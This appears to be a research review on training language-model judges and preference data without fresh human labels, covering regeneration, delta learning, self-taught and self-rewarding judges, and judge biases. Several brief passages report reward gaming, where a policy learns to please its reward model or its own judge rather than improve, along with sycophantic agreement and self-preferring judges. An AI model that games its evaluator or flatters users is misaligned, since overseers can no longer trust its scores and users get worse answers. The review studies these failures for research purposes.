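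Under either explanation, a developer with a weak or untuned policy benefits from training first on a varied old dataset and then on the policy's own responses. Zephyr reached 33.3% with one round of each, but only 19.2% with two rounds on its own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better without the old dataset, reaching 44.5% with two rounds on its own responses, compared with 40.6% when the first round used UltraFeedback.

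### A cheap way to choose

The same paper proposes a test for whether a policy is ready to learn from its own responses. The developer samples two responses per prompt from the policy, compares each with the two responses in the old dataset, and uses the reward model to pick the winners. If the old responses win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on the old pairs. Otherwise, the developer should regenerate the responses. The researchers used 2,000 prompts and estimate that the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training on the full dataset.

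Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 62% of these comparisons and Phi-2 won 23%. Zephyr won 40%, then 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback. The test correctly identified the better option in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models with three starting points each. In four of those 14, the two options finished less than a point apart.

The test was wrong in one case. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of PairRM's comparisons, which by the test meant regenerating again, but UltraFeedback's responses helped more (8.5 points against 5.5). When a GPT-4 judge compared Zephyr's responses with UltraFeedback's, Zephyr won only 46%. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the GPT-4 judge saw only UltraFeedback's preferred responses. But Zephyr had just trained on PairRM's labels, and it may have learned to score well with PairRM more than it learned to write well.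 Because the test depends on the reward model's accuracy, it is worth having people check a sample of the comparisons.

### Using the stronger model as the label

Old or weak models can also supply preference pairs without a reward model. If one model is generally stronger than another, a developer can mark all of the stronger model's responses as preferred. This method builds on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, who argue that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it would produce itself.

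Geng and colleagues used this to simplify the data behind Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. The original recipe starts from 271,000 prompts, samples responses from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and has GPT-4o score them. The scoring alone costs about $10,000. The simplified version, described earlier, always labels a 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. It matched the original on average and used about 6% as much computation to generate responses.

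Model size was a fairly accurate label, agreeing with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling the same responses with GPT-4o barely changed the trained model's average score (62.9 against 63.4). Even the correctness of the preferred answer may matter less than expected. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on maths solutions, pairs in which both answers were wrong still helped, and the best and worst combinations of right and wrong answers differed by only 1.1 points.

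The two models need to differ enough in quality. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap in quality widened, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Newer and stronger responses are not necessarily safer to train on, however. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model harmed the 8-billion-parameter policy. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The team suspects that this did damage because even the rejected responses were much better than the policy's own.

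*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious weakness. The study kept the prompts from a dataset of judge-labeled responses from many models, but regenerated the responses with pairs of models from the same family. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the original data but lost 0.1 when trained on the regenerated pairs.

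The trouble is that style can give the label away. Suppose a fraction p₁ of the larger model's responses have some feature, such as bullet points, and a fraction p₂ of the smaller model's do. Curci and colleagues show that someone who looked only at this feature could guess the label with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p₁ − p₂|

If the larger model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the smaller one 30%, the preferred response can be identified from bullet points alone in 80% of pairs. The policy can then lower its loss by copying the larger model's formatting. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in how often they use bullet points stays the same. In one of the regenerated datasets, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original. In another, a simple classifier given only the formatting could separate preferred from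 rejected maths answers almost perfectly.

Taking responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average results for three of the four policies tested. The gains remained well below those from the judged data, so using varied generators solves only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues had much more success with a single pair. The two teams trained different policies and used different generators, but neither team's experiments show which difference mattered.

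Developers have nevertheless adopted the method. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), every preference pair for the reasoning version of that open model combines a preferred response from Qwen 3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. For the version without long reasoning, the developers added pairs labelled by a language model and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other. Developers may want to check for side effects, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs with neutral content can pass on a habit of agreeing with the user.

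Regenerating both responses from the current policy avoids this problem. With a single generator, p₁ and p₂ are equal before labelling, so style predicts the label only if the reward model favours that style or the style correlates with quality.

### Mixing old and new pairs

Developers can mix old and new responses. Pan and colleagues added a small share of the policy's own responses to UltraFeedback pairs when training Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A 10% share raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses in the old data were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were low-quality. A 20% share brought no further gain in either case. Good old pairs can therefore still make up most of a dataset, but adding a few new responses doesn't compensate for poor ones.

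It matters which response in each pair is new. Suppose the old preferred responses are kept and the policy's latest outputs are used as the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that, when β is small, DPO on such pairs is nearly the same as training the policy to imitate the preferred responses. In their experiments, the two methods scored similarly on AlpacaEval, at 37.6% and 35.8%. This works while the old responses are better than the policy's, but once the policy has overtaken them, it is being trained to imitate responses worse than its own.

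Old data might also protect skills that new training neglects. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on chat and maths together, it rose to 57.3%, and the chat results didn't suffer. But the maths responses in that run were freshly sampled, so the experiment supports keeping old subjects in the training mix but doesn't test whether old preference pairs help. The Llama 2 team did reuse earlier models' responses to fix a loss of rhyming skills, but used them as examples to imitate and published no figures on the effect. A developer who wants to protect a skill could start by keeping its prompts and regenerating the responses, then fall back on the old pairs if the reward model can't judge the new responses.

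### The reward model is still old

Regenerating the responses moves the staleness from the pairs to the reward model. Athene-RM-8B, PairRM and the reward models that Xiao and colleagues used all learned from responses by earlier models, and each round of regeneration produces text a little further from that training data. This can make reward models much less accurate. Meta's character-chat reward models, for example, lost half or more of their advantage over guessing on the very next batch. Xiao and colleagues list their method's need for a strong reward model as a limitation.

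The damage an outdated reward model does depends on the kind of errors it makes. Random errors shrink the gains from training without reversing them. For instance, if the errors vary between responses as much as true quality does, half of the best-scoring response's lead is due to random error on average. A shared error, such as extra credit for length, is worse for regeneration because it favors the same trait on every prompt. The policy learns this bias, and the next round starts from a policy that already has it.

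The benchmark results may understate this problem. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use GPT-4 models as judges, and these may share some of the reward model's preferences. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't ask people to compare their final policies, so it isn't certain that users would see the full 30-point benefit.

A developer can check whether the reward model's labels are still reliable by having people label about 500 regenerated pairs in each round, without showing them the reward model's scores. With 500 pairs, the measured agreement between people and the reward model has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop. Some drop is normal as the policy's responses become more alike, so it helps to have several people label each pair and check whether they still agree with one another. If they do but the reward model no longer agrees with them,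 more regeneration will mostly teach the policy the reward model's mistakes. The developer then needs to replace the reward model as labeller, either by paying for fresh human labels or by training a judge that doesn't need them.

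## Can a judge be trained without any human preference labels?

A judge can be trained without new human labels, but so far not without any human influence. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues at Meta trained a judge on labels determined by how a model had written the responses. On a standard benchmark, it matched judges trained on human labels. However, it started as a chat model that Meta had already tuned on human preferences, and its agreement with people hardly rose on one of two tests. Other methods take their labels from written principles, the model's own judgments or a stronger model's answers, and these sources go out of date in different ways.

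### A worse response by construction

Wang and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. A model answers a user's prompt.
2. The same model writes an altered prompt, closely related but different in meaning, and answers that one as well as it can.
3. The second answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt.
4. The judge reads the two responses in random order and writes 15 verdicts, each with its reasoning.
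5. The developer keeps one verdict that picked the right response and drops the pair if none did.
6. The developer trains the starting model on the kept verdicts, and the new judge returns to step 4.

Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" The model answers 12:15. It then changes the question to when the train must leave to arrive at 9:40, and answers 7:05. Both answers are fluent and correctly worked out, but only the first answers the original question, so we know it is the better response without anyone comparing the two.

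Asking the model directly for a bad answer worked less well, possibly because deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot. After one round of training, the judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench with this method, compared with 83.8% with altered prompts.

The constructed label is sometimes wrong, because a response to the altered prompt can happen to answer the original just as well. Step 5 offers little protection against this. If the judge correctly rejects a wrong label 90% of the time, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) that at least one of its 15 verdicts matches the label. That verdict then enters the training data, along with an argument for the wrong response. Sampling many verdicts therefore keeps mislabelled pairs in the dataset as well as hard ones.

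### Better benchmark scores, similar agreement with people

The starting model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 75.4% on RewardBench. The judge reached 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same kind of judge scored 85.6% when Wang and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the synthetic labels, because the 85.6% for human labels comes from a single round, after which the human labels were ahead. Repeating the cycle with human labels raised their score to 87.0%. That leaves the synthetic labels only 1.3 points ahead, and a conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The synthetic labels therefore did about as well as the human ones, which is still impressive given that nobody had to compare any responses.

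On MT-Bench, which records people's choices between chatbot responses, the judge's agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Its gain on RewardBench was larger, probably partly because RewardBench tests the skill that the constructed pairs teach. Nearly all of that gain came from two of the four categories, Safety (69.2% to 91.5%) and Chat Hard (58.9% to 84.2%). In many Chat Hard pairs, much as in the training pairs, the rejected response answers a similar but different instruction. In the Reasoning category, the judge trained on human labels still scored higher, even though the synthetic data used only reasoning prompts.

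MT-Bench may also leave little room for improvement, since people disagree with one another and GPT-4 scored only 79.1%. On a third test, the human ratings in HelpSteer2's validation set, the judge's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. So the training brought the judge closer to human opinion, but by much less than the RewardBench score suggests.

### An untested claim about staleness

Wang and colleagues give staleness as a reason to avoid human labels, but they don't measure it. They never compare a judge trained on old responses with one trained on new responses. One model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, wrote both responses in every pair, and only the judge's verdicts changed from round to round. The experiment shows that a judge can improve by training on a fixed set of pairs, but it doesn't test whether the judge can keep up with a better generator.

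For a direct test, a developer would use the same prompts to build one set of response pairs with an old generator and another with a new one. They would then train a judge on each set and compare the two judges on human-labelled pairs from the current policy.

New responses might not be enough, though. Strong models rarely make an error as obvious as answering the wrong question. A newer generator would write better prose in both responses, but they would still differ mainly in whether they addressed the prompt. The earlier coverage argument therefore applies to constructed pairs too, and developers may need to build in subtler faults as their models improve.

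### Judges of answers about images

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, extended the method to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They built pairs in two ways:

- **Open questions:** For captions and long answers, the model writes a response and then a copy with wrong details. In their example, a busy downtown with glass towers of 40–50 stories becomes a quiet suburb with brick buildings of 10–15.
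- **Closed questions:** For multiple-choice or numerical questions, the model answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the preferred response, provided it appears at least five times, and a randomly chosen different answer becomes the rejected one.

The altered captions teach the judge to check the picture, because both versions sound plausible. The team also filtered verdicts more strictly than the text-only method did, keeping a pair only if the judge chose correctly whichever response came first. The share of data that passed rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

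The judge, built on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, improved from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench (51% in the abstract). That put it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 53.6% and behind GPT-4o at 62.4%. Each test item is a choice between two responses, so 53.8% is only a little better than guessing. On a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, the judge improved from 49.9% to 53.9%.

Results depended on whether the constructed faults resembled those in the test. Accuracy at spotting invented details rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. Accuracy on safety rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, and the team had built no pairs with harmful content. The choice of images also mattered, as correctness judgements improved on one set and worsened on another, more varied one.

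Surprisingly, judges trained on pairs based on the majority vote did better than judges trained on pairs based on the datasets' correct answers, by 8.6% on one group of closed questions and 9.5% on another. This was partly because more of the majority-vote pairs survived the filter, but a smaller advantage remained when Lin and colleagues cut the two sets to the same size.

### Written principles and the model's own concepts

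A developer can also write down what makes a response better and have a model apply the description. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic gave a model two responses and a principle, and asked which response followed the principle better. The model's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but the labels for helpfulness still came from humans. The general approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

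The authority of such a label comes partly from the people who wrote the principle and partly from the model that interprets it. Models' choices often differ from people's. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge matched the human vote on 68.1% of public Chatbot Arena pairs. The judge may be more accurate than this figure suggests. If a quarter of the votes were random mistakes, 68.1% agreement would mean the judge picked the better response 86% of the time.

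Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used a model that had not yet had any preference training. They assume that a pretrained model already has a concept of helpfulness, and they search for the set of labels that fits this concept best:

score = α · (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests the labels all follow one idea. The second part penalises contradictions, such as rating both A better than B and B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping only changes that raise the score.

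On a public dataset of chat responses, a Llama 3 70B model trained on these labels reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% when trained on human labels and 65.2% when trained on GPT-4o labels. Each human training label came from one annotator, while the test labels were the majority vote of four, so more careful human labels might have closed the gap.

The team then used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, not users, so they don't show that people would like the two assistants equally.

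The method can't discover a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues created a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing. A developer with an unusual standard therefore has to state it, and Wen and colleagues say people would still need to check that the model interprets a principle as intended.

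### Models that reward themselves

A policy can also label its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted a Llama 2 70B model to score its own answers, then trained it on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. Over three rounds, both its answers and its scoring improved. In meta-rewarding, the model also evaluates its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics.

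These labels stay current automatically, because the judge and the policy are the same model. But they are based only on the model's own judgments. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-judging amplifies the model's biases, and instead uses GPT-4o with tools such as web search as the judge. In one extreme case in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the share of answers that passed the model's own judging rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

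Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for agreeing with the consensus of other models, and its score on a maths test rose by 4.5 points. Rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer added 1.5 points, and rewarding correct answers added 5.5. However, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with itself worked about as well as rewarding it for agreeing with others.

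*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynPO, which builds preference pairs without using the policy to judge which response is better. SynPO trains a copy of the model as an "improver" to turn the current policy's answers into the answers GPT-4 Turbo gave to the same 18,000 prompts. The improver then rewrites the policy's answers to new prompts. The rewritten answer becomes the preferred response, and an answer from the starting model becomes the rejected one. A small reward model removes pairs whose answers score too similarly.

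SynPO also generates 50,000 new prompts per round. The model learns to write a question from a few keywords, and the team supplies keywords from random web pages. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for two models that had not yet had preference training.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| UltraFeedback's existing pairs | 21.5% | 22.0% |
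| Own responses ranked by a small reward model, four rounds | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| SynPO, four rounds | 34.0% | 32.1% |

Much of SynPO's advantage comes from GPT-4 Turbo. Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 directly on the 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers, and then on pairs in which those answers were preferred to the model's own. This achieved about 70% of SynPO's gain, with a score of 24.6%. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge may also give higher scores to a model trained to write like GPT-4 Turbo. The self-rewarding runs also used GPT-4 Turbo, including for 16,000 examples of how to judge. On Arena-Hard, both SynPO models did slightly worse after the fourth round than after the third.

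### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Newer judges learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches the label, instead of learning to copy verdicts that turned out to be right. The reward doesn't depend on how the judge reasons, so the judge can find its own approach.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges this way on 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 17,000 of them, the altered-prompt method produced the rejected response. The other 5,000 were pairs of solutions to maths problems, where an answer key identified the wrong solution. The trained judges often listed criteria and worked out their own reference answers before comparing the responses.

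Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, dispensed with constructed labels as well. Their judge gives several verdicts on each pair, counted as +1 for one response and −1 for the other, and the label is

label = sign( average of current verdicts + average of this pair's earlier labels )

If five of eight current verdicts favour A, their average is 0.25 in A's favour. If all the earlier labels favoured B, the total is −0.75 and the label remains B. Counting earlier labels makes labels more stable, but it makes an early mistake hard to correct.

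The table compares these judges before and after training. The human choices come from MT-Bench for the Self-Taught Evaluator and from Chatbot Arena votes for the others.

| Judge | RewardBench | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 75.4 → 88.3 | 77.8 → 78.9 |
| J1, 8B | 69.5 → 85.7 | 56.4 → 60.3 |
| J1, 70B | 85.4 → 93.3 | 65.9 → 66.3 |
| ConsistRM, 4B | 78.6 → 80.3 | 63.3 → 65.1 |
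| ConsistRM, 8B | 81.6 → 85.6 | 63.8 → 67.7 |

Like the Self-Taught Evaluator, the larger J1 judge gained a lot on RewardBench but almost nothing in agreement with human votes from Arena. It also gained 7.2 points on a test with objectively correct answers. The highest achievable agreement with Arena votes may be low, since even DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, agreed with only 68.0% of them. The smaller judges, which had more room to improve, did agree with more of the votes after training.

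ConsistRM's 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.5% over five benchmarks, ahead of the 72.5% that Liang and colleagues got from reinforcement learning with real labels. But self-made labels alone gave 72.2%. The other 1.3 points came from a small training bonus for critiques that resembled the judge's other critiques of the same pair, which the label-trained judge didn't get. Self-made labels came close to real ones in this test but didn't clearly beat them.

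Other recent judges still use preference data. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write scoring criteria and another to apply them, and rewards both for reproducing existing preference labels. *RightDiff* (2026), from November, draws on four public datasets, including one of about 80,000 pairs that its makers curated partly by hand. For code, it uses pairs made by inserting bugs into working programs, with telltale comments removed so the judge can't rely on them. Its reinforcement learning stage uses only 5,000 pairs, each of which an earlier version of the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. This concentrates training on comparisons the judge can get right but hasn't mastered.

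### What must be renewed when the generator improves

None of these methods removes the need for maintenance. The work depends on where the labels get their authority.

| Source of the label | What to renew |
|---|---|
| A fault built into one response (Self-Taught Evaluators, J1) | Both responses, and eventually the type of fault |
| The majority of the model's answers (vision-language judges) | The answers, and the questions once the model always answers them the same way |
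| Written principles (Constitutional AI, RLAIF) | The labels and the human checks on how the model interprets the principles; the principles themselves only when the standard changes |
| A pretrained model's concepts (unsupervised elicitation) | The labels, preferably with a newer pretrained model |
| The policy's own verdicts (self-rewarding) | The verdicts update with the policy, but someone has to check them against outside evidence |
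| A stronger model's answers (SynPO) | Those answers, once the policy is about as good |
| Agreement with the judge's own past verdicts (ConsistRM) | The pairs, and the stored labels if the standard changes |

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether updating the judge matters. Its system has a "challenger" that writes difficult tasks, a "solver" that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. In each round, the judge trains on two kinds of new answer pairs. In the first, the solver's answer is preferred to the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the second, an answer that the models assembled from solved subtasks is preferred to one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

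With a 4-billion-parameter challenger and solver, a frozen judge worked almost as well as an updated one for three rounds. After that, the solver stopped improving with the frozen judge but kept improving through the tenth round with the updated one. On open-ended tasks, the solver gained 6.8 points with the frozen judge, 60% of the 11.2 it gained with the updated one. On tasks with checkable answers or instructions, the figure was 82%. This is better evidence of a judge falling behind than anything in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and it fits the earlier finding that old standards stay useful longest on tasks with right or wrong answers.

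The constructed labels were often wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses, and its choices matched 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels in the first round but only about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. For the subtask pairs, agreement started at 21.1%, passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%. If the two kinds of pairs were equally common, only about 55% of the first round's labels were right. A developer using this method would do better to leave out the subtask pairs until a sample shows that their labels are mostly correct.

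*J-Zero* also isn't entirely free of human preferences. Its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model whose makers used human annotations to guide data collection. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that many self-trained judges still depend on supervised starting models, prompts that people wrote or judging formats that people designed.

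## Where do synthetic labels fall behind the models they are meant to judge?

Synthetic labels keep up best on tasks with right or wrong answers. On open-ended tasks, even judge models from 2026 often disagree with experts about the strongest models' responses, partly because the judges share those models' biases and mistakes. No judge, however capable, can infer from old data that people's preferences have since changed.

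### Why judges might keep up

There is good reason to expect judges to improve along with policies. Developers build both from the same models, so a new generation of models also provides better judges. Developers can also replace a judge immediately and rerun the labelling, without retraining human annotators. And judging may be easier than writing, since a reader can often spot the faulty step in a proof without being able to write a correct proof.

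*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) tested 11 open models as both writers and judges. Each model compared its own answers with those of seven other models, and the study scored the judges only on cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 in maths, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in coding.

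Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer in these cases, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but were more likely to prefer their wrong answers to correct ones. This happened less often when the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

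Synthetic labels can be accurate on average but still fail on the problems that the policy gets wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. This is a particular concern when the policy labels its own responses.

### A weaker judge saves at most half the human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much a judge can help to measure a model's quality. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's responses are good. People label n responses, and a judge labels the same n and a much larger sample. The developer can combine the two sources:

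estimate = average human label + λ · (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the n responses)

The term in brackets corrects for luck. If the judge rates the n responses below the rest, people probably saw a slightly worse batch than usual, so the estimate should go up. The constant λ sets how much weight this correction gets. With the best λ and an unlimited number of judge labels, the variance of the estimate is

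variance = (1 − ρ²) · (variance of a single human label) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's. Without the judge, the factor (1 − ρ²) would be missing. Adding the judge is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Saving factor | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
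| 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |

The factor at ρ = 0.9 drops to 3.8 with only ten judge labels per human label. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better when labels are yes-or-no and people label a random sample.

Their main theorem concerns new models that are at least as good as the judge. It assumes that

0.5 ≤ judge's rate of agreement with the true labels ≤ model's true score

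and concludes that ρ² is at most 0.5. The saving factor is then at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as before. The theorem treats the human labels as the truth. Comparing the two rates also makes sense only if judging is about as hard as the task itself.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. The judge then makes 100 errors, as many as the model. At best, it catches all 100 wrong answers and its own errors are all false alarms, so only half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are actually wrong. In that case, ρ² is 0.44 and the saving factor is 1.8. If the two error rates stay equal as they fall, the factor approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

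A more accurate judge raises the limit on savings, to a factor of 4 if it makes half as many mistakes as the model. High agreement alone doesn't guarantee savings. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that rejected a random tenth of its answers would agree with the truth 82% of the time and report the correct average score, but its labels would save nothing.

The savings were often smaller in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the savings from using the leading models of mid-2024 as yes-or-no judges stayed below a factor of two, except when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The savings from using GPT-4 were also below a factor of two when Dorner and colleagues compared its choices with experts' on MT-Bench.

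If its scores aren't corrected, a judge can rank models stronger than itself in reverse order. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and several new models correctly answer every question the judge would, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those additional correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### What carries over to training

The theorem and the variance formula concern estimating a model's average quality. Training has a different aim, and a model can end up better than the labels it learned from. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, below the smaller models' 79.2%, because the smaller models had already trained on each task.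 Training on the smaller models' labels raised the larger models to 82.5%, while training on correct labels would have raised them to 86.3%.

The factor of two therefore doesn't limit how much a policy can learn from synthetic labels. But the false alarms in the example above probably matter in training too. Even in the best case, half of the judge's objections were wrong, so a policy that learned to avoid everything the judge rejected would give up as many good answers as bad ones. The developer must also check whether training worked, and the limit applies directly to that check because it is an estimate of quality.

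### Judges share mistakes with the models they judge

Goel and colleagues also measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. The team's version also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

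Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble an accurate judge. But the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

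The overlap may grow as models improve. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Similar mistakes also seem to make synthetic labels less useful for training. In the experiments with smaller and larger models, the larger ones gained less on tasks where both made similar mistakes.

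Agreement among language-model judges is weak evidence that a label is right. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares how language models and experts choose between replies to hateful posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one judge, OLMo 2 32B, averaged 0.39 with other language models but only 0.11 with the experts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of 42 judges, also warns against treating consensus among models as agreement with people.

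### Judges favour models trained on related text

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge can also favour a model because that model learned from the judge's own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these "students" against each other.

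The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that two judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this excess across the two judges, each paired with its own student.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect doesn't appear with every pair of judges. The table shows how the score for Mistral students changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

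| Relationship to the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned by imitating whole answers. When the large models only labelled pairs of responses for DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. The drop is encouraging for synthetic labels on the policy's own responses, but less so for methods such as SynPO, which builds on whole answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

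The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, so the bias probably comes from familiar style rather than recognition. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini judges, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on maths questions. A developer who labels data with one model and tests the result with a closely related one may therefore see progress that users don't.

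### Self-preference and length bias in recent judges

Self-preference was still common among models in 2026. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with their authorship hidden.

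On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, which again suggests that they respond to style. But the study compared each judge's rankings with those of other models, and the planned review by doctors was incomplete, so the results don't show which rankings were closest to clinical judgement.

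Some apparent self-preference is uncertainty about which answer is right. A model that got a hard question wrong may also struggle to judge the answers to it, and may choose its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with a similarly inferior one from another model. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, judges often chose the other model's answer too. This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured.

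Extra preference for a model's own inferior responses was concentrated in stronger models, at least within one family. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen 2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters showed no extra preference, but it was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

Confusion is also a poor explanation for some of the results on doctors' questions. Random ranking would pull the best answers down towards the middle, but Claude Opus 5, which wrote the highest-ranked answers overall, placed its own answers about one position higher than the other judges did.

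The evidence on judges' bias towards long answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tests 21 judges with 541,000 judgements, reports that the bias is now tiny, whereas research from 2023 found a large effect. Ansari and colleagues found that a medical answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. Longer answers may be more complete, so this isn't proof of bias. A developer can test for bias by asking people to compare long and short responses that the judge rated very differently.

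### More labels don't cancel a shared preference

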